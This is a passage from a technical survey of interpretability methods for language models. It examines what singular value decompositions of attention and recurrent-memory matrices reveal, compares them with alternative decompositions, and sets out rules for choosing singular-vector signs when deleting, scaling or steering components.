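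If a and b from the example are the only features and the head detects a, this formula gives a vector proportional to a − 0.5b, which is perpendicular to b and 30° from a. This vector is a good detector because it responds to a and not to b, but it isn't the direction in which the model represents a. A singular vector can therefore serve exactly one concept without pointing in that concept's direction.

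Franco and colleagues estimated how uneven GPT-2's features are, using the directions found by a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in for the features. When they made the toy model's fixed features similarly uneven, the mean cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which they regard as good alignment. But in the two-association example, v₁ has a cosine of 0.87 with both a and b, so a cosine of this size doesn't show that a vector corresponds to only one concept.

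### More concepts than components

If an attention head has 64 components and handles 200 concepts, some concepts have to share a component. Representing more features than a model has dimensions is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the topic.

The SVD cannot separate three concepts whose reading directions lie in one plane. Suppose the reading directions are 120° apart, and each concept has strength 1 and a writing direction perpendicular to the others. Then both nonzero singular values are √1.5, and any direction in the plane is equally valid as a singular vector. The SVD returns two perpendicular reading directions, at most one of which can match a concept.

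Superposition works because models are not linear throughout. In the smallest case, described by Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension. If the features are rare enough, a decoder that sets negative numbers to zero can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The two features can share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so training can favor placing unrelated concepts on one axis. Without the attention head, the 20 features in Franco and colleagues' ten-dimensional toy model formed exactly ten such pairs.

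Sparse optimisation looks for the fewest features that explain a vector. Its advantage over a linear map grows with the number of features that are active at once. According to the survey, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in that number, while sparse optimisation can use a width that grows linearly, apart from a logarithmic factor. Measuring v·x is a linear readout, so other active features can disturb it even if v is exactly right.

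Neurons can respond to several concepts even without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular features also produce such neurons if they are rotated away from the neuron axes. The SVD can handle that case because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it fails when the features overlap.

### Is the strongest stretch the important one?

Franco and colleagues also studied real attention heads, in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, on a task that requires the model to complete a sentence with the right name. They took the difference between an attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens, and split it among the singular components. In the Pythia heads, one to four components typically accounted for the difference. This sparse pattern disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, so the axes of the SVD have some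 special relation to what these heads compute.

The components that contributed most to the attention score were often among those with the smallest singular values. Large measurements can make up for a small σ. A component with σ = 10 and two measurements of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score, while one with σ = 1 and two measurements of 2 adds 4. An analyst who interprets only the ten components with the largest singular values in such a head may miss the ones that determine where it attends.

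The result is better evidence that a small subspace is involved than that each singular vector represents a single concept. In the two-association example, the input a also involves only two components, even though both are mixtures.

### What the SVD finds in a recurrent memory

Recurrent memories make a good test because the stored items are known. Such a memory is a sum of value-key products,

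S = Σ vₜkₜᵀ

with older terms shrunk by the layer's decay. (Here v is a value, not a singular vector.) The SVD recovers the stored pairs if the keys are perpendicular to each other, the values are too, and the strengths ‖vₜ‖‖kₜ‖, after decay, all differ. If two tokens have the same key, S contains only (v₁ + v₂)kᵀ, and no decomposition of S can separate their values.

These conditions can't hold for long texts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* that the rank of S is at most the number of tokens or the dimension of the memory, whichever is smaller. A 128-by-128 memory can therefore have at most 128 components. After 64,000 tokens, it has received 500 pairs for each of them, although decay will have erased many of those pairs.

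The keys are also far from perpendicular. Jiang and colleagues collected the keys, values and queries of three hybrid models as the models processed books. A single direction usually held 39 to 74% of the energy of each set. With random tokens as input, the share rose to between 72 and 90%. This shared direction therefore doesn't depend on the text's meaning, and the first component of the memory largely reflects this direction.

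To see the effect, store ten associations whose keys all contain the same unit vector m:

kᵢ = 0.8m + 0.6dᵢ

Each key has its own vector dᵢ, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to m and to the other dᵢ. If the ten values also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the first singular value is 2.6 and the other nine are all 0.6. The first component reads a direction 13° from m and writes an equal mixture of all ten values. It holds 68% of the energy but contains almost no information about which value belongs to which key. That information is in the other nine components, whose axes are arbitrary because their singular values are equal.

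*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* measures the effective rank of a memory as the sum of all σ² divided by σ₁². By this measure, the memory with ten associations has a rank of only 1.5. The paper also shows that an uneven memory is fragile because a query along a weak direction produces a weak output, which any error along the strongest direction can overwhelm. In the example, the relative error can grow by a factor of 2.6/0.6, or about 4.3.

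Sun and colleagues define rank differently from Jiang and colleagues, which makes their results look inconsistent. They count every singular value above one ten-thousandth of the largest. In Qwen3-Next, about half the recurrent heads stayed at a low rank and the others rose to the maximum, and each group contained mostly the same heads whatever the text. But by this count, a memory with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.001 has a rank of 128, even though its first component holds 99.99% of the energy. A head can therefore have full rank in one paper and only a few important components in the other.

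High rank didn't mean that a head was important. Sun and colleagues found that the low-rank heads were indispensable for reasoning, and they removed enough high-rank heads to save 38.9% of the cache memory while largely maintaining accuracy.

Many newer layers, known as DeltaNet layers, first erase what the memory already returns for the new key. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* shows that this amounts to storing a corrected value, the new value minus the memory's current answer. Suppose such a layer erases at full strength and stores a→e₁, then b→e₂, with a·b = 0.5 as before. The result is

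S = e₁(a − 0.5b)ᵀ + e₂bᵀ

Since a − 0.5b is perpendicular to b, this is already an SVD, with singular values of 1 and 0.87. It recovers the newer association exactly. The older one keeps its writing direction, but its reading direction is now 30° from a. Storing the pairs in the opposite order would reverse which association is recovered exactly. Erasure can therefore make a memory easier to decompose, but in trained models the erasure is usually partial and the values also overlap.

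### Decompositions with other assumptions

Other methods replace perpendicularity with a different assumption or use information that W does not contain.

| Method | Information used besides W | Perpendicular vectors | Can exceed the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | none | both sides | no |
| Varimax rotation | meaningful coordinates | one side | no |
| Independent component analysis | the layer's inputs | not required | no |
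| Non-negative factorisation | meaningful coordinates | not required | yes |
| Tensor decomposition | related matrices | not required | yes |
| Sparse dictionary | many activations | not required | yes |
| Parameter decomposition | the model's behaviour on many inputs | not required | yes |

**Varimax**, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, rotates a set of vectors so that each has a few large entries and many small ones. If e₁ and e₂ are coordinate axes in the two-association example, varimax rotates u₁ and u₂ back to e₁ and e₂, and the matching reading vectors become exactly a and b. This works because the stored writing directions are perpendicular. Rotating v₁ and v₂ instead could not recover a and b, which are not perpendicular, because rotation keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular. Varimax can single out one set of axes, up to sign and order, but only if the individual coordinates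 are meaningful. Coordinates that correspond to neurons or vocabulary tokens may be, unlike those of the residual stream.

**Independent component analysis** uses the inputs instead, like the rotation for equal singular values in the previous section. Kanavati and colleagues explain that it also works when the true axes are not perpendicular, as long as at most one source is Gaussian. But it assumes that the sources are independent, which is a strong assumption for language, where France and Paris tend to appear together.

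Forbidding negative entries is not enough to make a non-negative factorisation unique. For example, when W has the rows a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866), it can be split by rows into the two stored associations, or by columns into two other non-negative parts, which write (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.866). An analyst needs a further condition to choose between these splits, such as requiring each part to have a coordinate that no other part uses.

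Tensor decomposition can identify the components when a single matrix leaves them ambiguous. If a second matrix contains the same associations in different proportions, such as W′ = 2e₁aᵀ + e₂bᵀ, then the eigenvectors of W′W⁻¹ = 2e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ are the true writing directions. The same calculation works if the writing directions overlap. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that such decompositions are unique, up to scale and order, under fairly mild conditions. However, it is difficult to find matrices that really share their components.

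In a related approach, *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) used the gradients of a toy model's loss to split the model into ten subnetworks made of rank-one parameter tensors. Each subnetwork corresponded strongly to one input feature, and the coefficients recovered from the subnetworks matched the true ones with an r² of 0.92. This shows that the method can find known parts, but not that it finds them better than the SVD does.

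**Sparse dictionaries** are trained to explain each activation with as few directions as possible. If most inputs contain either a or b, a dictionary with those two directions needs one term for each of those inputs, while v₁ and v₂ need two, so the preference for fewer terms selects a and b. In theory, enough sparse data can determine the directions, but training takes a lot of compute and may not find them. Shi and colleagues cite a result that autoencoders with directions barely changed from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

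*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) provides a partial comparison with the SVD for recurrent memories. Young trained a dictionary of rank-one matrices, called atoms, on the memory of Qwen3.5-0.8B, then replaced the model's memory write at one token with an atom. At 92.4% of the positions tested, this changed the model's predictions less than deleting the write did.

Young also trained an ordinary dictionary, which treats the memory as one long vector, and took the first singular component of its atoms. In a Qwen head, the two methods tied at about 91%. For a Mamba-2 and an RWKV-7 model, Young gave the atoms the same form as the model's writes (diagonal in Mamba-2, rank two in RWKV-7). The matched dictionary scored 82.9% in Mamba-2, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary one, and both methods were near chance in RWKV-7. This baseline still trains a dictionary before using the SVD, so the comparison gives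 little evidence about the SVD of the memory itself.

A more direct check compared the first principal direction of the writes with the model's own writes for three atoms, giving cosines of −0.216, −0.045 and −0.075. The sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, so only the small sizes of the cosines matter, although Young describes the direction as anti-correlated or nearly unrelated. The test is also weak, because one direction could hardly match three different writes.

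The dictionary had its own serious drawback, which was that fewer than 1% of its atoms reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9 when Young retrained it from different random starting points. The SVD would have returned the same axes each time, up to sign, wherever the gaps between singular values were large enough.

### Splitting the weights by what they do

Parameter decomposition also learns its components, but it splits the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the components should add up to the original weights, that as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and that each should be as simple as possible. The paper's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, then trains those few to reproduce the model's output.

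In the two-association example, suppose the layer after W subtracts 0.5 from each output and sets negative results to zero. For the input a, W gives (1, 0.5), which becomes (0.5, 0). The term e₁aᵀ alone gives the same final result, and e₂bᵀ alone is enough for the input b. But either input needs both singular components. This difference cannot be determined from W alone, because it depends on the later nonlinear step and on which inputs occur.

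Braun and colleagues recovered individual features from a toy model that held them in superposition, which the SVD cannot do when features outnumber the rank. Their method needed a lot of computing resources because every component was as large as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced this requirement by splitting each matrix into rank-one terms, as the SVD does, but allowing more terms than the matrix's rank.

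Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The earlier, stochastic version removes supposedly unnecessary terms in random combinations and checks that the output is preserved. The newer version, VPD, searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. They liken VPD's decomposition to an SVD with more terms than the rank, chosen by their effect on the rest of the model. They found the terms highly interpretable, and some of those in attention layers spanned several heads, which a separate SVD of each head would split up. No theorem guarantees that these terms are unique.

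Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features*, and it did much worse. They gave a language model four texts on which one component was active and a fifth from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's success rate was 37% on a GPT-2 matrix, 20% on one from Gemma-2-2B and 22% on one from Qwen-3-8B. Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each term to a feature in the network's activations, scored 68%, 62% and 57%.

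These are tests of a rival method on one matrix per model, so VPD might do better with different training. The better-scoring method also has drawbacks. Cao and colleagues train the terms to reproduce the matrix's output on real activations and drop VPD's other training objectives, so the terms need not add up to W. They trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, whereas an SVD takes minutes and needs no text.

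They describe earlier work with the SVD as limited in interpretability, but did not include the SVD in these tests. Running singular components from the same three matrices through the odd-one-out test would give a direct comparison.

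## Rules for choosing a sign

After choosing an axis, an analyst still has to decide which end to call positive. Choosing axes by statistical independence, as Kanavati and colleagues do, doesn't determine the sign either. Both signs are mathematically valid as long as u and v flip together, so the rules in use differ only in what an analyst can claim afterwards.

### Making the largest entry positive

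The simplest rule is to find the entry with the largest absolute value and make it positive. The version in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, has spread to other software. Kossaifi, Hashemizadeh and Meyer, who borrowed it for the tensor library TensorLy, give its purpose as deterministic output. In PyTorch it takes a few lines:

```
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(W, full_matrices=False)
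i = Vh.abs().argmax(dim=1, keepdim=True)
s = Vh.gather(1, i).sign()        # +1 or -1 for each component
Vh, U = Vh * s, U * s.T
```

This code finds the largest entry of v by absolute value. Using u instead can give the opposite sign. If u = (0.8, −0.6) and v = (0.6, −0.8), the largest entry of u is positive and needs no flip, while the largest entry of v is negative and does. scikit-learn's *Version 1.5* (2024) made a similar change to its principal component analysis, which now takes the sign from the component's own entries instead of the transformed data, so that all its solvers agree. Rerunning an old script after the upgrade can therefore reverse a vector's sign.

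The rule also works poorly when the two entries largest in magnitude are nearly tied and have opposite signs. It leaves v = (0.71, −0.70) unchanged, but turns (0.70, −0.71) into (−0.70, 0.71). Two checkpoints of a model can therefore have almost the same axis but get almost opposite vectors.

Bro and colleagues dismiss the rule as ad hoc. *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction* (2021), written for researchers who record brain activity, calls it principled. The disagreement is partly about the data. In a brain recording, each entry belongs to an electrode at a known place on the head, so "positive at the strongest electrode" has a physical meaning. The coordinates of a residual stream have no such meaning. For a direction in the stream, the rule guarantees only that someone else with the same matrix and the same code will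 get the same sign, barring ties.

### Aligning with a reference vector

An analyst can also fix a vector r in advance and flip v whenever v·r is negative. Dask's *svd_flip* works this way, putting all the vectors in a "shared but arbitrary half-space". It uses a vector of ones as r, so it flips v when the sum of v's entries is negative. The entries of v = (0.6, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4) sum to −1, so Dask flips the vector, while the largest-entry rule leaves it unchanged.

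References are most useful for comparing several decompositions. To follow a component through training, an analyst can take v from one checkpoint as r and align the other checkpoints with it. The brain-recording tutorial similarly aligns results across people. It averages everyone's results without flipping any, flips those that correlate negatively with the average, and averages again. This assumes that most people's results start with the same sign. If seven of ten vectors are v and three are −v, the first average is 0.4v, which is a usable reference. If the signs were evenly split, the vectors would cancel and the average would contain only noise.

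After alignment, the analyst can say that +v is the same end as in the reference r, provided v·r is well away from zero. Alignment does not establish what +v represents unless the meaning of r is already known.

### Voting by the data

Bro and colleagues wanted a sign that says something about the data. Their principle is that a singular vector should point the same way as the data vectors it represents. For a matrix X and one component σuvᵀ, the algorithm goes as follows:

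1. Subtract all the other components from X. (This makes no difference for an ordinary SVD, but it matters for related methods whose components overlap.)
2. Project every column of X onto u. Square each projection p, give the square the sign of p, and add up the results. This is the left score, Σ sign(p)p².
3. Project every row of X onto v and compute the right score in the same way.
4. If both scores are positive, keep the vectors. If both are negative, flip both.
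5. If the scores disagree, follow the one with the larger absolute value.

The last step is necessary because u and v can't flip separately. It also helps when one side is close to a tie.

With this rule, the eigenfaces that had turned into photographic negatives between runs came out with the same sign each time. The three leading vectors of a set of 61 fluorescence spectra also kept their signs in all 100 resamplings.

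Bro's page *Sign correction in SVD and PCA*, which includes MATLAB code for the method, describes it as choosing the direction in which most of the vectors point, but the score also depends on the size of the projections, because it adds their squares with the original signs. If the projections on one side are 3, −2 and −2, two of them are negative and so is the mean of all three, but the score is 9 − 4 − 4 = +1.

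Centring the data (subtracting the mean) makes this more noticeable. The projections 4, −2 and −2 have a mean of zero, so the data as a whole points neither way. The score is 16 − 4 − 4 = +8, so the rule picks the side with fewer, larger values. That can be a sensible convention, but an analyst who uses it should call that side "the end with the more extreme cases", not "the end where most cases lie". Bro and colleagues warn that centring can leave one side's sign close to arbitrary.

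### Who votes in a weight matrix?

The rows of a table of countries are observations. The rows of a weight matrix are not, and the algebra shows what the algorithm does with them. In an exact SVD, uᵀX = σvᵀ, so the projections of the columns onto u are simply the entries of v multiplied by σ. In the same way, the projections of the rows onto v are σ times the entries of u. The two scores are therefore

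left score = σ² Σ sign(vⱼ)vⱼ² and right score = σ² Σ sign(uᵢ)uᵢ²

The algorithm measures how lopsided each vector is and makes the more lopsided one mostly positive. In the second component of the two-by-two example, u = (0.707, −0.707) scores zero and v = (0, 1) gets the highest possible score, so the algorithm uses v to choose the sign.

There is little reason to use this rule for a value-output matrix. Both vectors lie in the residual stream, where the sign of an entry depends on arbitrary coordinates. If v had 4,096 random entries, its sum Σ sign(vⱼ)vⱼ² would typically be about ±0.03, whereas a magnitude of 1 means that all the entries share a sign. The larger of two accidental imbalances would then determine the choice of sign. The rule makes more sense where each coordinate has a meaning, as in the output embedding, whose left singular vectors have one entry per token.

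A better rule uses the inputs that the layer receives. An analyst can run the model on text, average v·x over the tokens, and flip the signs of both singular vectors if the average is negative. The result doesn't depend on the coordinates, because v and x rotate together. The average of v·x equals v·x̄, where x̄ is the mean input, so this rule also aligns v with a reference vector, x̄.

Among the pronoun components that Ahmad and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, the one in layer 9, head 7 had "their" and "they" as its top words, but its measurements were negative on both the "he" and the "she" prompts. Voting by the mean flips its sign, so the top words now come from the end of the component that the model used on these prompts.

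The component in layer 10, head 9 shows the limits of choosing the sign by the average input. Its mean was −0.273 for "he" prompts and +0.652 for "she" prompts. With equal numbers of each, the overall mean is +0.19 and the "she" end counts as positive. With 80% "he" prompts, the mean is −0.09 and the sign flips, although the component is unchanged. A claim about the sign therefore has to include the text used, as in "on these prompts, the average input lies towards +v". Even that is not very informative for a component that uses both ends, since the average can be near zero while single measurements are far from zero in both directions.

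### Contrasting prompts

State matrices, which stack hidden states, are closer to the data Bro and colleagues considered, because each row is an observation. An analyst should use only the right score, which combines contributions from these observations, and leave out the left score, which comes from the columns, the coordinates of the residual stream.

If we subtract the mean row from such a matrix, the right singular vectors of the result are the *principal components*, the perpendicular directions in which the hidden states vary most. Representation engineering, a line of work that Andy Zou and colleagues named in 2023, uses them to find directions for concepts such as honesty. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the method, researchers collect pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, subtract one hidden state from the other in each pair, and take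 the first principal component of the differences at each layer. They can then measure the concept by projecting hidden states onto this direction, or steer the model by adding or subtracting it.

Subtracting the mean causes a problem here. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that if every difference were exactly the concept vector, the differences would have no variance and the first principal component would be undefined. With noise, the component exists but can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the concept lies along the first coordinate and four pairs give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their mean is (2, 0). Subtracting it leaves only (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first principal component is (0, 1), the direction of the noise.

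One remedy is to subtract in the opposite order for half of the pairs. Reversing the last two gives (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, −1) and (−2, 1). The mean is now zero, the variance is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the first principal component is the concept axis (1, 0). But the projections are 2, 2, −2 and −2, so their mean and the score of Bro and colleagues are both zero. Reversing the pairs recovers the axis but removes the information about its sign, which can only be restored from a record of which pairs were reversed.

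*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) follows this procedure with about 6,000 pairs of slow and fast answers to mathematics problems. For 4,000 of the pairs, it computes half of the differences from slow to fast and half from fast to slow, then finds the first component of the combined set. It averages the projections of the slow-to-fast differences onto the component and multiplies the component by −1 if the average is negative. It uses the remaining 2,000 pairs to check that the component separates the two kinds of difference.

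### Using labels

Other work sets the sign with the same kind of information. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) projects the differences onto each component, correlates the results with labels (1 for correct code, 0 for incorrect), and uses the correlation to set the sign separately for each layer. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for steering, compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples and flips v if the positive average is lower.

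The difference between those two averages is v·(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean hidden states of the positive and negative examples (v has length 1). So this rule aligns v with a reference too, but with one that has a meaning. In code, three of the rules differ only in r:

```
r = r_old                                # v from another run
r = X.mean(dim=0)                        # average input
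r = X_pos.mean(dim=0) - X_neg.mean(dim=0)   # labels
s = (Vh @ r).sign()
```

Without labels, an analyst who adds a supposed honesty vector has an even chance of making the model less honest. Steering several layers at once is worse because each layer has its own decomposition. The signs can therefore differ between layers, and when they do, the additions partly cancel.

Labels can also set the sign for components of a weight matrix. They show which group lies further towards +v, whereas the average input shows which side the inputs lie on. In the layer 10 component, the "she" mean minus the "he" mean is 0.925, so +v is the "she" end whatever the mix of prompts. In the layer 9 component, the difference is +0.16, so labels keep the original sign, with +v as the "she" end, while the average input flips it. Both choices are correct, because the inputs lie on the negative side but the "she" prompts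 are less negative. Reporting only "positive means she" would wrongly suggest that "she" prompts have positive measurements.

Choosing the correct sign doesn't help if the component doesn't separate the classes. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) tested how well each of the first five principal components of contrast-pair differences classified examples from nine datasets. On a dataset about cities, the first component was 99% accurate when the hidden states came from the answer token. When they came from the full stop, its accuracy fell to 51%, while the second component reached 97%. On a dataset of comparisons, also at the full stop, the fourth component was the first to reach 94%. Flipping a two-way classifier with 49% accuracy only raises its accuracy to 51%, so no sign rule helps a component that performs at chance. The labels should first show that the component separates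 the classes, preferably on examples not used to choose its sign.

If labels are available, the difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, can itself serve as the direction, so that the labels determine both the axis and its sign. Many people now use this method. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls it the most established way to build a steering vector, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* chooses it over principal components for its simplicity.

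Researchers still use principal components when they want several directions at once. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) projects both v and −v onto the vocabulary for each of the top ten components in three models. The positive ends tended to give analytical words such as "reasoning" and "rationale". The negative ends gave a mix of agreement words, such as "indeed" and "truly", and rare fragments of computer code, so the label "agreement" would have described them only partly.

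### Testing the effect

Labels show which examples lie towards one end of a direction, but pushing the model towards that end can change its behaviour in the opposite way to what the labels suggest. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports steering vectors, built as differences in means from labelled examples, that moved behaviour in the wrong direction. The measured behaviour changed by −0.028 for a sycophancy vector in a Mistral model, −0.010 for a toxicity vector in a Llama model, and −0.006 for a refusal vector in a Qwen model.

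The paper's explanation is that the vectors had picked up surface features, such as wording and answer format, which happened to go with the opposite behaviour. It locates these features in the directions of sharpest curvature, which it finds as eigenvectors of a matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). Projecting the vectors onto the flatter directions changed the three effects to +0.317, +0.390 and +0.013. (Eigenvectors have arbitrary signs too, but a projection is sign-invariant, so this repair needs no sign rule.)

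The first two corrections are substantial, but the original effects are so close to zero that "did nothing" describes them about as well as "steered backwards". The refusal vector hardly worked even after correction.

A test of behaviour should try both +v and −v. The paper also steered with random vectors, and in most conditions 60 to 86% of the results moved away from the target. A random vector is as likely to be v as −v, so if the two had opposite effects, the rate should average about 50%. Unless the sample of random vectors was unlucky, pushing the model in almost any direction must often have weakened the behaviour. An analyst who tried only +v and saw the behaviour weaken would be wrong to flip the sign on that evidence, because −v might weaken it too.

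The analyst should add the steering vector, subtract it, and compare both results with the unsteered model. If the behaviour increases in one case and decreases in the other, the analyst can describe the vector by its effect, such as "adding this at layer 20 makes refusals more likely on these prompts". For a singular component, the vector to add is the writing direction u, and the result does not directly show which inputs activate the reading direction v.

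### When a network takes singular vectors as input

A sign rule is harder to get right when a further computation uses the vectors, because the rule has to work for every input without anyone checking.

*VDW-GNNs* describes networks for data at points in space, such as wind measurements. For each point, the method computes an SVD of the offsets to neighbouring points and uses the left singular vectors as a local set of axes. The matrix U_iU_jᵀ then converts between the axes at points i and j. Since this matrix changes if one vector flips and its counterpart doesn't, the method compares the vectors for each pair of points and flips any vector at j that has a negative dot product with its counterpart at i. The individual signs remain arbitrary, but the conversion no longer depends on them.

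The paper's rule requires every vector at one point to have a positive dot product with every vector at the other, which is generally impossible. If the axes at i are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those at j are the same pair turned by 30°, the dot products of the second vector at j with the two axes at i are −0.5 and 0.87. Flipping that vector makes the first product positive but the second negative. The rule works if it compares only the first vector with the first, the second with the second, and so on.

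Agreement between pairs also doesn't guarantee agreement around a loop. For example, if three points have first axes at 0°, 60° and 120° in a plane, the first and second axes have a positive dot product, as do the second and third, but the first and third have a negative one. Flipping any axis changes the sign of two of the three dot products, so at least one pair always disagrees. Converting from the first point to the third through the second can then give a different result from converting directly, but a proof in the paper assumes the two results are equal.

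Murata and Hotta's vision model turns singular components into tokens, and the signs of these components can vary from image to image. They add that the signs can also depend on the machine, because of rounding in parallel computation and the random numbers used in their fast approximate SVD. They don't include a mechanism to keep the signs consistent.

The squared score of Bro and colleagues would suit such a model better than voting by the mean. Suppose an image has 100 patches, and a left singular vector is proportional to +1 on 30 foreground patches and −0.5 on the 70 others. The entries add up to −5, so voting by the mean would make the foreground negative. If the foreground covers 40 patches instead, the sum is +10 and the foreground stays positive. The squared score is positive in both cases, at 12.5 and 25, because it gives more weight to the stronger foreground entries, the same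 property that made it misleading as a majority vote.

However, no rule can avoid sudden flips altogether. If a vector v turns slowly through 180°, it ends at −v, which lies on the same axis. Any rule must therefore return the same vector at the end as at the start, so its output has to jump somewhere along the way. A network that receives that output will process two nearly identical inputs very differently at the jump.

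A network can also avoid choosing a sign by taking vvᵀ as input, or by processing v and −v separately with the same function f and adding the results, f(v) + f(−v). Derek Lim, Joshua Robinson and colleagues used the second method in SignNet (2022), for eigenvectors of graphs. With either method, the rest of the network receives the same input for both ends of an axis. That suits a graph, where the sign carries no information, but it would discard the difference between "hot" and "cold" if those were the two ends.

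## Deleting, scaling and adding along a singular vector

Some edits, such as deleting a singular component, need no sign rule because they have the same effect whichever way the component's vectors point. Adding one of the vectors to a model's activations does need a rule, because the wrong sign pushes the model the opposite way.

### Which edits depend on the sign

We can classify an edit by writing down what it adds to the output or the residual stream h, then replacing u and v with −u and −v.

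| Edit | What it adds | After a joint sign flip |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the component | −σ(v·x)u | the same |
| Multiply σ by α | (α − 1)σ(v·x)u | the same |
| Project u out of h | −(u·h)u | the same |
| Add c units of u | cu | the opposite, −cu |
| Set the measurement to a | σ(a − v·x)u | the same only if a changes sign too |
| Delete one end | −σ max(0, v·x)u | deletes the other end |

In the first three rows, u appears twice or together with v, so the minus signs cancel. In the fourth row, u appears alone.

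The second component of the two-by-two example has σ = 1, u = (0.707, −0.707) and v = (0, 1), and the outputs are again scores for "hot" and "cold". For the input (1, −2), the matrix gives (0, 2.828). Deleting the component gives (1.414, 1.414), a tie, whichever sign the SVD routine returns. Adding 2u to the original output also gives a tie. But if the routine had returned −u, adding twice that vector would give (−1.414, 4.243), which doubles the lead of "cold".

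In PyTorch, with the activations `h` stored as one row per token:

```
U, S, Vh  = torch.linalg.svd(W, full_matrices=False)
u, v      = U[:, k], Vh[k]
deleted   = W - S[k] * torch.outer(u, v)
rescaled  = W + (alpha - 1) * S[k] * torch.outer(u, v)
projected = h - torch.outer(h @ u, u)
added     = h + c * u                  # depends on the sign
```

For a single matrix W, deleting the component σuvᵀ is the same edit as projecting u out of the matrix's output, because uᵀW = σvᵀ and therefore (I − uuᵀ)W = W − σuvᵀ. The two edits differ when the projection is applied to the residual stream, because it then also removes what other layers wrote along u.

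*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses this algebra to build a projection into a model. It replaces every matrix W that writes to the stream with W − ddᵀW, where d is the unwanted direction. Multiplying ddᵀW by a factor between 0 and 1 weakens d instead of removing it. A constant offset such as cu doesn't depend on the input, so it can't go into a weight matrix, though a bias could hold it in layers that have one. The paper also points out that amplification can't create a feature that is absent. If v·x is zero, multiplying σ by ten changes nothing, while adding u still changes the output.

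A model stores W_O and W_V but not their product, so an edit to the value-output matrix has to be made to one or both of them. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) sets one singular value of the product to zero and splits the result into W_O = U√S and W_V = √S·Vᵀ. Replacing W_O with (I − uuᵀ)W_O gives the same product and leaves W_V unchanged, which is safer in newer models where several heads share one W_V.

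None of this removes the ambiguity that arises when singular values are equal. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) has two singular values of 1. Deleting its "first component" changes the output for (1, 0) to (0, 0) in one valid decomposition and to (0.5, 0.5) in another.

### Names that fit only one end

Sign invariance means that two analysts make the same edit, but they can still describe it wrongly. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of plus and minus errors in mathematics, gives a clear case. It takes the output embedding's row for "−", subtracts the row for "+", multiplies the result by the final normalisation's learned weights, and scales it to length 1. With d as this direction, the edit is

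h → h − α(h·d)d

The measurement h·d becomes (1 − α)(h·d), so α = 1 sets it to zero and α = 2 reverses its sign. The paper calls this "subtracting the minus direction", which fits when h leans towards minus. When h leans towards plus, the same formula removes the plus component at α = 1 and pushes the model towards minus at α = 2. Replacing d with −d would reverse the name but leave the edit unchanged.

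Zhong and Raghunathan avoid the sign problem in their monitor for fine-tuned models by using both a lower and an upper limit. For each writing direction u of the weight difference, they record the lowest and highest cosine between u and normal activations, and flag any token whose cosine falls outside that range. If the range is −0.1 to 0.3, flipping the sign of u changes it to −0.3 to 0.1, and the monitor flags the same tokens. With only an upper limit, the flagged tokens would depend on the sign. After flagging a token, they can project u out of its activation.

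A weight edit can't delete one end and keep the other, because an edit that removes σ(v·x)u for the input x also removes −σ(v·x)u for −x. Deleting only one end requires a check while the model runs, such as subtracting the component only when v·x is positive, and the analyst has to know which end to delete.

Merullo and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small show that deleting a component can leave much of its role undetected. In a prompt such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", some heads steer a later head away from the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues measured this effect as the later head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting a single component from one of the earlier heads usually lowered this score by 7 to 14%. Taken alone, this result suggests that the component's role is to suppress attention to the repeated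 name.

They then replaced a head's output with positive and negative multiples of the component's writing direction. The repeated name came first in half of the 200 prompts and second in the other half. Multiples of one sign steered the later head away from the first name, and those of the other sign steered it away from the second, regardless of which name was repeated. The component therefore encodes a position, and deleting it removes both possible values. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

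When the prompt contained more than two objects, scaling one component could move the later head's attention only to the first or last, because a single axis has only two ends. Scaling combinations of three components moved attention to the objects in between, and accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64% to 86%. Merullo and colleagues used the position of the correct answer to choose each combination, so the result demonstrates control over the model but doesn't provide a way to improve it on new questions.

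### Deleting backgrounds from CLIP

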